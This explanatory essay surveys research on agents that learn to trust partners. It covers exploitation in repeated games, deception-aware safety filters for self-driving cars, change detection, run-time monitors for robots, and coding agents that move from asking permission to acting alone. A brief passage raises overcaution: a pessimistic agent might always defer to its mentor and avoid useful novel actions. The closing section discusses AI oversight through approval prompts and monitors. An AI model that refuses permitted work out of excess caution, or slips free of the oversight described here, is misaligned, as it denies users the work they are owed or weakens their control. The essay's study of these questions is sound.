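Pedestrians wait for a gap in traffic partly because a driver might not stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but the worst result is for both to go. Self-driving cars avoid risk by design, so the model predicts that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of them without fear.

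DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, use payoffs for chicken that fit this crossing. The car's payoff comes first:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car gives way | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Car keeps going | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Giving way guarantees the car 0.25, its maximin value, so a car that always gives way has an exploitability of zero. But a pedestrian who knows this will cross every time and earn 1, while the car never gets more than 0.25. Exploitability measures only how far an agent can fall below its maximin value, so it doesn't include what a partner gains by keeping the agent at that value.

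In a guest blog post, Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes a scenario for 2050 in which the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked because pedestrians take advantage of self-driving cars that always stop for them. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, Millard-Ball thinks this could slow the adoption of self-driving cars but could also encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking. Not everyone would call this exploitation, because where the law gives pedestrians priority, a car that always stops only gives them what they were already entitled to.

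The prediction also depends on whether pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports. Suppose human drivers fail to stop for one pedestrian in 10,000, automated cars always stop, and a pedestrian steps out only if the risk is at most one in a million. If all cars look alike, at least 99% of them must be automated before this pedestrian steps out. If automated cars are easy to recognise, the pedestrian can step out in front of the first one. Millard-Ball's result comes from a model, so it shows what pedestrians could gain but not how many will act on it.

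Pedestrians hold back from stepping in front of a human driver because the driver might really hit them, and no designer can give a self-driving car that deterrent. Traffic lights or an agreed order of priority can divide the waiting between cars and pedestrians without threatening anyone.

### Behaving well until it matters

Suppose the agent and its partner in the joining game have worked together successfully for 20 rounds. The agent has earned 5 in each round instead of the 3 it would have earned alone, so it is 40 ahead. In round 21 the stakes are fifty times larger. Working alone earns 150, while joining earns 250 if the partner does its part and nothing if it doesn't. If the agent joins and the partner doesn't do its part, the agent loses 150 compared with working alone and ends up 110 behind overall. It would need 75 successful small rounds to make up for the loss.

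After 20 successes in a row, a 95% confidence sequence puts the partner's success rate above about 0.74, which is higher than the 0.6 needed to make joining worthwhile. But all 20 successes came in small rounds, in which even a selfish partner may have had good reason to cooperate.

Suppose the partner earns 2 from cooperating in a small round and 3 from betraying the agent, after which the agent never joins again. Betrayal in a small round gains the partner 1 but loses it 2 for every later round they would have shared, so a selfish partner keeps cooperating as long as more rounds are to come. In the large round, betrayal gains it 50, more than it could earn from another 24 small rounds. A loyal partner and a selfish one would both have succeeded in all 20 small rounds, so by Bayes' rule those successes don't change the odds that the partner is loyal, and neither would 1,000 of them.

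Trust built at low stakes therefore doesn't justify relying on a partner at high stakes. A risk budget has to cover the largest single loss, which is 150 here, whatever the average loss. A ledger that lets past gains offset later risks gives only partial protection, because a patient partner can build up the balance on purpose. With a floor of 90%, the ledger would let the agent join the large round after nine rounds alone and 58 successful joint rounds. If the partner then betrayed it, the agent would still be above its floor but 34 behind what it would have earned by always working alone.

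The agent is safer if it divides the large job into fifty small ones and checks the partner's work after each. If the partner then betrays it, the agent loses 3 before it can stop. This doesn't work for a confidential file, which a partner can leak all at once.

### Three requirements for an unknown partner

Powers and Shoham set three requirements for an agent. The first two, given earlier, are that it earns nearly a best response's payoff against a chosen class of opponents and nearly the maximin value against everyone else. The third is that it does about as well against a copy of itself as in a good *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium is good if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.

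Their own algorithm begins by bullying, which means committing to the strategy that would earn it the most if the opponent responded as well as possible. After a trial period, it checks whether the opponent's actions look like random draws from fixed probabilities, and if so, it plays a best response to them. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has worked, and responds to the opponent's recent actions if it hasn't. If its average payoff drops below its maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy for a while.

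In a tournament of many kinds of games, each played for 200,000 rounds, this algorithm did better than the other methods against every opponent except itself. But it always gave way to an opponent that never stopped bullying. In Powers and Shoham's version of chicken, the bully then gets 4 and the algorithm gets 1.

The algorithm still satisfies the standard, because 1 is the most that anyone can earn against a player who never gives way. All three requirements concern how well the agent does against a given opponent. They don't cover the possibility that people who know how the agent works will choose to bully it.

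### Making bullying unprofitable

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm called LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to remove the incentive to bully. They define a fair result as the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In chicken, the players can achieve this by tossing a coin each round to decide who goes first. Each then averages 0.625.

LAFF is designed for three kinds of opponent. The first follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last few rounds. The second, a *follower*, learns the best response to whatever strategy the agent settles on. Some followers accept any deal the agent can enforce, while others insist on their fair share. The third kind may do anything.

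LAFF doesn't know which kind it has met, so it tries its sub-strategies in order of how much they could earn. These are the steps, with the targets for chicken:

| Step | What LAFF does | Moves on if its average is clearly below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns a best response | 1 |
| 2 | Insists on the most profitable result it can enforce | 1 |
| 3 | Learns a best response | 0.625 |
| 4 | Insists on the fair result | 0.625 |
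| 5 | Learns a best response | 0.25 |
| 6 | Plays its maximin strategy | Stays here |

At first, LAFF allows a large gap between its average and the target, because a short run of bad results proves little. This allowed gap shrinks the longer LAFF uses a sub-strategy. Starting with the highest target keeps LAFF from settling for a fair share when the opponent would let it earn more.

While LAFF is learning a best response, it tests for exploitation by checking whether its own average reward stays clearly below a fairness threshold set by the designer, such as 0.625. While it is playing its maximin strategy, it checks whether the opponent is earning more than its fair share. If LAFF detects exploitation in either case, it switches to insisting on the fair result.

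In chicken, this means LAFF keeps tossing the coin and goes first whenever it wins, even if the opponent goes too. An opponent that always goes first then earns 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5. It could have averaged 0.625 by accepting the result of the coin toss. LAFF averages only 0.125, half of what it would have earned by always giving way.

In other games, an opponent can profit from breaking the arrangement once. LAFF then spends several rounds holding the opponent's payoff as low as it can. It chooses the smallest number of rounds for which

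(rounds of punishment) × (opponent's fair share − opponent's maximin value) ≥ (opponent's largest gain from breaking the arrangement) + (a small margin).

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a single defection earns 1 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. Each round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by the same amount, so one round only cancels the gain, and LAFF needs a second to cover the margin.

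DiGiovanni and Tewari call an algorithm *non-exploitable* if an opponent can't benefit from bullying it. They consider opponents that follow a fixed rule that keeps the agent clearly below its fairness threshold and would earn the opponent more than its fair share if the agent played its maximin strategy. Against a non-exploitable algorithm, such an opponent can't average more than its fair share in the long run. They prove that LAFF has this property with high probability, provided some fair result is enforceable.

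LAFF's total regret over *T* rounds also has a proven limit, which grows roughly with *T*²ᐟ³, so playing eight times as many rounds halves the limit on average regret per round. Regret is measured against a standard that depends on the opponent. For an opponent that follows a fixed, non-exploitative rule, the standard is the payoff from the best response. For a follower, it is the target in step 2 or step 4. For other opponents, it is the maximin value, but this guarantee excludes opponents that would earn too much from LAFF's maximin strategy. LAFF may punish those opponents at its own expense, so it lacks the guaranteed minimum payoff that Powers and Shoham required against every opponent.

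In the experiments, where LAFF and seven other algorithms played 11 games of 200,000 rounds, punishment reduced the bully's earnings more than LAFF's. A bullying algorithm averaged 0.91 against an ordinary learning algorithm, which earned 0.63. Against LAFF, the bully averaged 0.61, a drop of 0.30, and LAFF earned 0.49, which was 0.14 less than the ordinary learner. Of the eight algorithms, LAFF itself earned the most against LAFF, so someone who expects to meet it has a reason to use it too. However, pairing a bully with an ordinary learner was also stable, and if both sides chose to bully, they earned less than 0.5 each.

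In three of the games, LAFF's regret kept growing at a steady rate against opponents it should have handled well. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that its tests were hard to tune or needed more than 200,000 rounds, which is already far more than most people will ever play with a single machine.

In step 2, LAFF also bullies its partner by taking as much as the partner will accept. In chicken, this leaves an accommodating partner with a payoff of 0.25. A designer whose agent works with people could leave that step out. A self-driving car can't use LAFF's punishment, because it would have to keep driving at half of the people who refuse to wait.

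### Punishing an honest mistake

People forget things, misunderstand instructions and drop what they are carrying. Suppose a partner does its part in 95% of rounds and the agent permanently stops cooperating after the first failure. The partnership then has a 64% chance of ending within 20 rounds, even though the partner never tried to take advantage of the agent.

Milder rules can also let one mistake start a long run of retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma, if two players copy each other's last move and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. During that time, each averages a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.6.

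LAFF is less sensitive to single mistakes because it uses averages over many rounds, and its designers can set the chance of a false alarm. But while LAFF is learning a best response, its test measures only LAFF's own earnings, which a tired or inexperienced partner can lower as much as a bully does. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that LAFF may punish opponents who gain nothing from their behaviour, although it only needs to punish those who do. They suggest this may not need changing in practice, because an opponent has no incentive to commit to a strategy that also hurts itself. But incentives don't prevent a partner from doing badly because of tiredness or inexperience.

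*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes strategies that take the partner's gain into account. The agent keeps a running total called *guilt*. When the partner departs from the arrangement, the agent adds the partner's payoff in that round, minus what the partner would have averaged under the arrangement, plus 0.1. The agent punishes the partner only while the total is above zero.

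In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects once earns 1 instead of 0.6, so the count rises to 0.5 and the agent defects in the next round. If the partner cooperates in that round, it earns nothing, the count drops to zero, and the punishment ends. In Crandall's version of the stag hunt, a partner who goes after a hare by mistake earns 0.75 instead of 1. The count stays at zero, so the agent doesn't punish the mistake.

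This works only if the agent knows what its partner gained. The agent can't tell whether a colleague who missed a deadline was ill or spent the day on something more rewarding. In the joining game, it doesn't need to know which to protect itself, because it can work alone for a while. If the failure was an accident, the partner loses some help but isn't deliberately punished.

### Planning against someone who misleads

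Withdrawing after a failure is too late if the failure is a collision. Adaptive conformal prediction is especially easy to abuse, because someone can stand still on purpose until the robot's margin has shrunk and then step in front of it. Although the method limits how often its predictions fail, the person can still choose when they fail.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of deception in the safety calculation. In its main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 m/s, while a rider can travel at up to 8 m/s but in only one direction. As the person moves, the car updates its belief about whether they are walking or riding.

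An ordinary safety filter treats the car's current belief as fixed. If the car considers a Segway unlikely, the filter either ignores the possibility for the whole manoeuvre or guards against it throughout. Hu and colleagues instead calculate which combinations of positions *and beliefs* are safe. Leaving out the part about reaching the destination, the safety of a combination *z* is

*V*(*z*) = the smaller of *g*(*z*) and [max over the car's actions of min over the person's plausible actions of *V*(next *z*)],

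where *g* is negative if there is a collision or the car has left the road. A combination is safe if *V* is at least zero.

An action counts as plausible if it is available to any type that the car currently considers at least 20% likely. The person may choose plausible actions that mislead the car, for example by moving in ways that suit both types. But before the person can move at a speed only a Segway rider could reach, their earlier behavior must have kept or made a Segway plausible. The car can therefore work out in advance how its belief would change and whether it would still have time to react.

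The car can also make the person reveal whether they are on foot. In one simulation, the person alternated between the two kinds of movement to keep the car uncertain. The car turned left, and the person's response showed that they were on foot. A pedestrian couldn't get back in time to block the car, so the car turned right and passed in front of them.

The team simulated a simplified version 1,000 times for each method. In some runs, the person also took actions that belonged to a type the car considered as little as 5% likely, which broke the 20% rule:

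| Car's method | Failures, rule kept | Average time, rule kept | Failures, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the likeliest type | 11.0% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Ignores types below 20% | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Always guards against both types | 0.0% | 6.3 s | 0.0% |
| Deception Game | 0.0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

When the person kept to the rule, the new method was as safe as permanent caution and almost as fast as the optimistic car, but it was hardly safer than ignoring unlikely types when the person broke the rule.

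This weakness was much clearer in a fuller simulation, which had too many possible states to solve exactly, so the team trained the car and a deceptive person against each other. The Deception Game car failed in 5.7% of runs when the person followed the rule and in 36.4% when the person didn't. A car that always guarded against both types failed in 8.1% of runs where the person didn't follow the rule, but it usually ran out of time before getting past. When the person simply headed for a destination somewhat erratically, the Deception Game car failed in 0.5% of runs.

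These results come entirely from simulations, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply when the team approximates the solution by training. A patient deceiver can also exploit the rule. A real rider can travel at walking pace until the car's estimated probability of a Segway falls below 20%, then accelerate at once. A designer can lower the threshold to zero, but the car then has to guard against every type all the time.

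### When several agents face one manipulator

Some learning algorithms provably prevent one form of manipulation, at least in the long run. Game theorists call an algorithm *non-manipulable* if its opponent can do no better by changing strategy over time than by using the same strategy in every round. To be non-manipulable, a single agent that also wants low regret must have no *swap regret*, meaning it couldn't have earned noticeably more on average by consistently replacing one of its actions with another.

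In the joining game, one such replacement is to work alone in every round in which the agent joined. If this wouldn't have improved the agent's results, the partner must have done its part in at least about 60% of those rounds. Over many rounds, a partner who builds trust and then betrays it can't push that figure lower, so it gains nothing over a partner who does its part at random slightly more than 60% of the time.

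Even with this protection, the agent may earn barely more than the 3 it would get alone. In chicken, a non-manipulable agent gives way to someone who always goes first, since always going first is also a fixed strategy. And one large betrayal hardly affects an average over enough rounds.

The problem becomes harder when several agents learn separately. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace where sellers use pricing algorithms and the owner tries to profit from how those algorithms learn. Even if no seller has any swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group.

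Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this without knowing what the owner wants. In each round, the sellers calculate a Nash equilibrium of an artificial game in which the owner's payoff depends on how far the results to date have drifted from those a fixed strategy could produce. The sellers' equilibrium strategies keep the drift from building up. After *T* rounds, the average result is within √(2/*T*) of the allowed set, or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds.

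Calculating all those equilibria can take impractically long in large games. The researchers prove that no design can avoid this in general. They take any two-player game and add an owner who can bet that one of the players would gain by switching to a particular action. If the players are not close to an equilibrium, the owner profits from the right bet. Algorithms that reliably kept the owner's profit near zero would therefore have to find an approximate equilibrium. If such algorithms were fast, they would give a fast randomised method for finding equilibria in every two-player game, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

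The proof concerns algorithms that must work in every game, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for particular ones. Earlier researchers had found protection against manipulation in some repeated auctions. The difficulty also depends on the agents making their random choices separately. A fleet of robots with one owner can share a secret source of random numbers and act as a single learner, but competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do that, and regulations may restrict what they can share.

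## When should the agent return to its default, and can it?

Partners can change without meaning any harm. A worker may get tired, hurt a wrist or hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift. The agent then needs the caution it gave up, so it must notice the change and still be able to return safely to its default.

A long run of good experience makes the change harder to notice. Suppose the partner in the joining game does its part 50 times in a row and then stops. The agent assumes that its partner is either reliable or unreliable and never changes, and it started with even odds between the two. The 50 successes have raised the odds of "reliable" to about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Each failure divides the odds by 6, and joining looks better than working alone until the agent's belief that its partner is reliable falls below 40%. That takes 23 failures in a row, during which the agent earns 69 less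 than it would have earned alone.

When a partner becomes unreliable but still does its part 40% of the time, the agent takes longer to detect the change. It stops joining after about 56 rounds on average.

A simple remedy is to cap the belief at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Three failures in a row reduce those odds to 16.5, then 2.75, then 0.46, which is a belief of 31%. The agent then stops joining, having lost 9 instead of 69.

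The cap also causes false alarms, because a reliable partner fails in one round out of ten and sometimes has a bad run. These are approximate averages for an agent whose belief starts at the cap:

| Cap on belief | Failures in a row before the agent stops joining | Rounds to notice that the partner has become unreliable | Rounds before a false alarm with a reliable partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 60 |
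| 99% | 3 | 7 | 740 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 10 | 8,000 |

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent can see. If it can see the partner's effort even while working alone, one success raises its belief from 31% to 51%, and it can join again. If it can see that effort only when it joins, it never observes a success, and it forgoes an average of 1.5 per round until it risks another trial. If the partner copies the agent's last move, a false alarm also confirms itself, because the partner then stops doing its part too.

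### Detecting a change

The agent can also allow for the chance that its partner changes. Suppose it assumes a 1% chance each round that the partner has switched type. Its belief then levels off at about 98%, however long the run of successes, and three failures are enough to stop it joining. If it assumes a chance of 1 in 10,000, it takes five. The designer has to choose this rate, usually with little evidence about how often partners change.

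The agent can also discount old evidence, as the drone in an earlier section did. For example, it could raise its odds to the power 0.9 before each update. The odds would then level off at about 3,300 to 1 over a long run of successes, and the agent would stop joining after four failures. Discounting also lowers the agent's confidence when it learns nothing new. Its belief would fall to 73% after 20 rounds without seeing its partner, which seems sensible for a colleague who has been away.

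Statisticians also use sequential tests designed to detect a change. One of the best known is the *cumulative sum* test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In the joining game, the agent can run this test by keeping a score that starts at 1. A failure multiplies the score by 6 and a success divides it by 2.25, but the score never drops below 1. The agent returns to its default when the score passes a set limit. With a limit of 148.5, it returns in exactly the same rounds as it would with a 99% cap on belief.

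A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. Raising the limit tenfold makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds only about three rounds to the average delay. That delay matters little in the joining game, but three more observations may be too many for a robot moving towards someone. The test also requires specifying what kind of change to detect. *SafeAdapt-Poker* avoids this by comparing an opponent's recent actions with the longer record.

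### Returning sooner than it left

The agent is usually better off with separate thresholds for joining its partner and for going back to working alone. If only average payoff mattered, it could use one threshold, joining above 40% and working alone below it. But an agent whose belief is near 40% would then keep switching, and its partner couldn't plan around it. The payoffs may also leave out the worst consequences, such as someone being injured because the agent returned to its default too late, which is more serious than the work lost by returning too early.

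A designer could have the agent stop joining when its belief falls to 40% but start again only when it reaches 95%. After the three failures that lowered its belief to 31%, the agent would need five successes in a row to rejoin.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, compare lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing on someone. But one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off, which would leave them without its protection.

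### Is the default still available?

Even an agent that detects a change immediately may be unable to return to its default, because a default that was safe at the start may no longer be safe in the agent's current situation. The robot halfway up the stairs with a cabinet can't start working alone, and the delivery robot can't stop safely in the middle of the corridor.

Robot designers solve this by requiring a way out before every movement. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, use the following procedure for a robot arm:

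1. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe.
2. At each step, the computer takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop.
3. It checks this combined plan against everywhere a person could reach before the arm stops.
4. If the plan passes, the arm carries out the short piece of intended movement. If it fails, the arm follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

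The guarantee follows by induction. The arm is safe at the start, and each new movement begins only if a verified way to stop exists at its end. If the next check fails, the arm can still use the stopping plan that already passed. The guarantee therefore holds even if the learned controller that proposes the movements is unreliable.

The argument depends on the final state being safe. For the delivery robot, every plan that enters the corridor must include leaving it on the other side. For the robot with the cabinet, the nearest safe state may be the next landing, with the cabinet on the floor. The robot needs its partner's help to get there, so no plan for the robot alone can guarantee that it will.

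### How much does a verified way out cost?

This procedure is the basis of a system called SARA shield. Its original version stops the arm before anyone can touch it, which rules out handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, therefore adds a second mode that slows the arm to 5 mm per second before any contact.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, allow faster contact if its energy is low enough. The limit depends on whether the person can move away. For a hand struck by an edged tool, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move but only 0.02 joules if the robot's arm could trap it against something. The shield checks for possible trapping at every step and applies the matching limit.

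The team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed with a blunt tool:

| Safety method | Planned movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stops if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% |
| Stops at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Limits contact energy, always allowing for trapping | 82.3% |
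| Limits contact energy according to the type of contact | 92.6% |

With a real robot and a person who could react to it, the last method completed 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. In collision tests with measuring equipment, no contact exceeded its limit.

The guarantee holds only if the shield has the person's position to within a stated error and delay, and no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. The robot also needs a map of everything it could trap someone against. The person must not actively move into a harmful contact, so the energy limits don't cover someone who swings an arm into a moving tool.

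The researchers tracked people with a motion-capture system, which few workplaces have. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use cameras instead. A neural network predicts the person's movements for the next 0.4 seconds, and conformal prediction sets a region around each joint. The shield then checks the arm's braking plan against these regions, here without allowing any contact. The team compared the method with the standard assumption that people may move at up to 2 m/s in any direction:

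| | Standard speed assumption | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Median volume of the predicted region | 0.686 m³ | 0.090 m³ |
| Predictions with at least one joint outside its region | 0.29% | 1.30% |
| Dangerous failures in 265 billion simulated placements | 0 | 4 |
| Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The regions are 7.6 times smaller, but the limit on dangerous failures is almost six times higher. That limit is still just below one in a million per hour, the figure that robots working with people commonly have to meet. The researchers point out that meeting this figure isn't enough for certification, which also requires safeguards such as protection against hardware faults.

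The figure depends heavily on the test. The simulation has someone in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, so a busier workplace would need its own calculation. The team also set the regions using recordings of one person and tested them on recordings of another. Even with billions of random placements, the test can't show how the system would perform with people who move differently from those two.

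The system also handles unfamiliar situations itself. If a camera image differs too much from the training data, the system keeps using its last accepted prediction instead of stopping at once. On the recorded data, this increased the share of valid motion predictions from 69% to 75%, while the average position error grew by 2%. But the conformal guarantee doesn't cover reused predictions, so when the camera input is unfamiliar, the system relies on an old forecast without that guarantee.

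In tests with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, although Thumm and colleagues don't report how many tests they ran.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

An agent can fall back to a simpler controller instead of stopping. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor checks a controller that nobody can fully verify and switches to a simpler, verified one when necessary. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which switches completely from one controller to the other.

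Like a safety filter, the monitor has to step in before harm becomes unavoidable. It therefore keeps the system within its *recoverable* states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a set of safe states that the system will never leave once the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a robot drives towards a staircase at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs

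*v*²/(2*a*) = 1.5²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.45 m

to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds and the robot is 0.5 m from the edge, the robot could still stop in time. But by the next check it would be only 0.425 m away, so the monitor has to switch now. In general, it may leave the adaptive controller in charge only if the system will still be recoverable at the next check.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had two verified backup controllers and had to stay within 1 m of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the proposed action would lead and checked whether either backup could recover from there. It returned control only once the robot was well inside a smaller region around the path, which is a physical version of using two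 thresholds.

The team deliberately introduced faults into the main controller. When the simulation matched the mathematical model exactly, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot it did not. These results combine all the circular tracks and backup settings:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
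|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof covered a simplified robot whose wheels didn't slip and whose motors responded immediately. Jäger and colleagues compensated by making the robot look further ahead, but they chose the distance by trial and error, so the original proof no longer explains why the robot is safe. Even 70 takeovers without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

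The design can also fail if the monitor shares the adaptive controller's mistakes. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that estimates conditions such as friction or an extra load as it drives. Its safety filter uses the same estimate as its driving policy, and the safety guarantee holds only if the error in that estimate stays below a known limit. Similarly, an agent that wrongly considers its partner reliable shouldn't use that belief to decide whether it can still return to its default.

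The monitor can also depend on assumptions about other people. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) relies on the assumption that another vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, so a swerve could make a supposedly recoverable state unrecoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the monitor and the backup must work correctly themselves.

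*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. A neural network can then serve as the backup, provided the system always has a checked sequence of commands to fall back on.

### What a sudden retreat does to people

A person who has worked smoothly with a robot for an hour stops watching it. They hold out a hand for a tool without looking, or shift their grip because the robot has always taken the weight at that point. If the robot suddenly returns to its cautious default, it may meet its own safety criteria but cause the person to drop the tool or leave them holding a cabinet alone.

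Auto GCAS offers some evidence about how people respond to abrupt transfers of control. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system's designers made such takeovers acceptable to pilots. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system always uses the same manoeuvre, which pilots know from training, and tells them when it takes and returns control. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. The designers also studied when pilots would pull up, and decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

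A familiar manoeuvre and a clear signal would probably help a robot's partner too, but waiting until the last moment could hinder them. A pilot is normally flying the aircraft, so a late takeover keeps them in control for as long as possible. Someone carrying a cabinet with a robot needs early warning that the robot may stop helping. Pilots are also trained for the takeover, while most people working with a robot won't be.

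The agent can give a warning before it is sure enough to retreat. With belief capped at 99%, it is still 73% confident after two failures. It could keep helping but ask whether something is wrong, or suggest putting the cabinet down on the next landing. The dish-unloading experiment gives some support for these partial retreats, since people rated a robot that slowed or paused when they fell behind better than one that kept presenting dishes. But those pauses suited what the person was doing, and a retreat caused by a false alarm might not.

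The agent can also soften the change by blending the two controllers, gradually giving the cautious one more weight. This makes the movement smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If one controller would pass a person on the left and the other on the right, their average may steer straight at the person. Finishing a verified step and then switching is safer, as long as the plan for that step ends with both the person and the robot safe.

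## How does an AI agent move from asking permission to acting alone?

The usual safe default for a software agent is to ask a person before acting. Many coding agents, which write code and run commands on a developer's computer, start this way. They show the developer each proposed file change or command and wait for approval. Answering takes time, so frequent users tend to let the agent ask less often.

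### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a theoretical agent that decides for itself when to ask. It can hand any decision to a *mentor*, a person or program that its designers already trust. The agent has a list of hypotheses about how its world works and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

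1. It collects the most probable hypotheses until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the strategy with the best worst-case result under these hypotheses.
3. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true.
4. If the mentor's result beats its own worst case by more than a random amount, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose. Otherwise it acts.

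Suppose the agent in the joining game starts with even odds between a reliable and an unreliable partner, and has learned that its mentor always joins. With β at 95%, it has to consider both types. Joining an unreliable partner earns 2 on average and working alone earns 3, so the agent works alone. When it draws "reliable" in step 3, the mentor would average 4.5 by joining, so the agent may hand over the decision. After four successes in a row, its belief in "reliable" is 96%, and it no longer considers the other type. It then joins without asking, because the mentor would do no better. With β at 99% it needs six successes, and at 99.9% it needs nine.

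Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

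The safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the agent deleting a customer database. For each such event, the agent's list of hypotheses includes a twin of the true one. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts a payoff of zero forever. Nothing the agent sees before the event can distinguish the two, so the twin never becomes less probable relative to the original. If β is high enough to keep the twin under consideration, any strategy that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

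The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the starting probability of the true hypothesis and *c* is the twin's probability relative to it. If *w* is 10% and *c* is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which makes the true hypothesis more probable. But even with *w* close to 100%, β would have to be 99.999%.

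The designer needs to know only roughly how hard the event is to recognise by computer, and doesn't have to describe it. The guarantee lasts for the agent's whole lifetime, but it doesn't cover an event once the mentor has caused it. If the mentor has shared a draft with a colleague, the agent may share drafts too. Sharing a *confidential* draft is a different event, but more complicated events generally require a higher β.

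The theory has major limitations. The calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the mentor has to be someone who would not cause the disaster. There is also no limit on how long the agent needs to match the mentor, because in an unrestricted world a single action may lead to a situation the agent can never leave. In a forum post about the paper, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could be confident was safe. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that such an agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the same pessimism discourages the agent from doing useful things that nobody has done before.

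In Cohen and Hutter's setup, a mentor chooses the action, whereas a developer who answers a permission request only judges an action that the agent has chosen. Judging can be harder than choosing. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never have carried it out themselves.

### What do people allow?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with other agents that use its models. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. They can also interrupt the agent during a *turn*, the time from when it starts working until it stops. Both became more common with experience:

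| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

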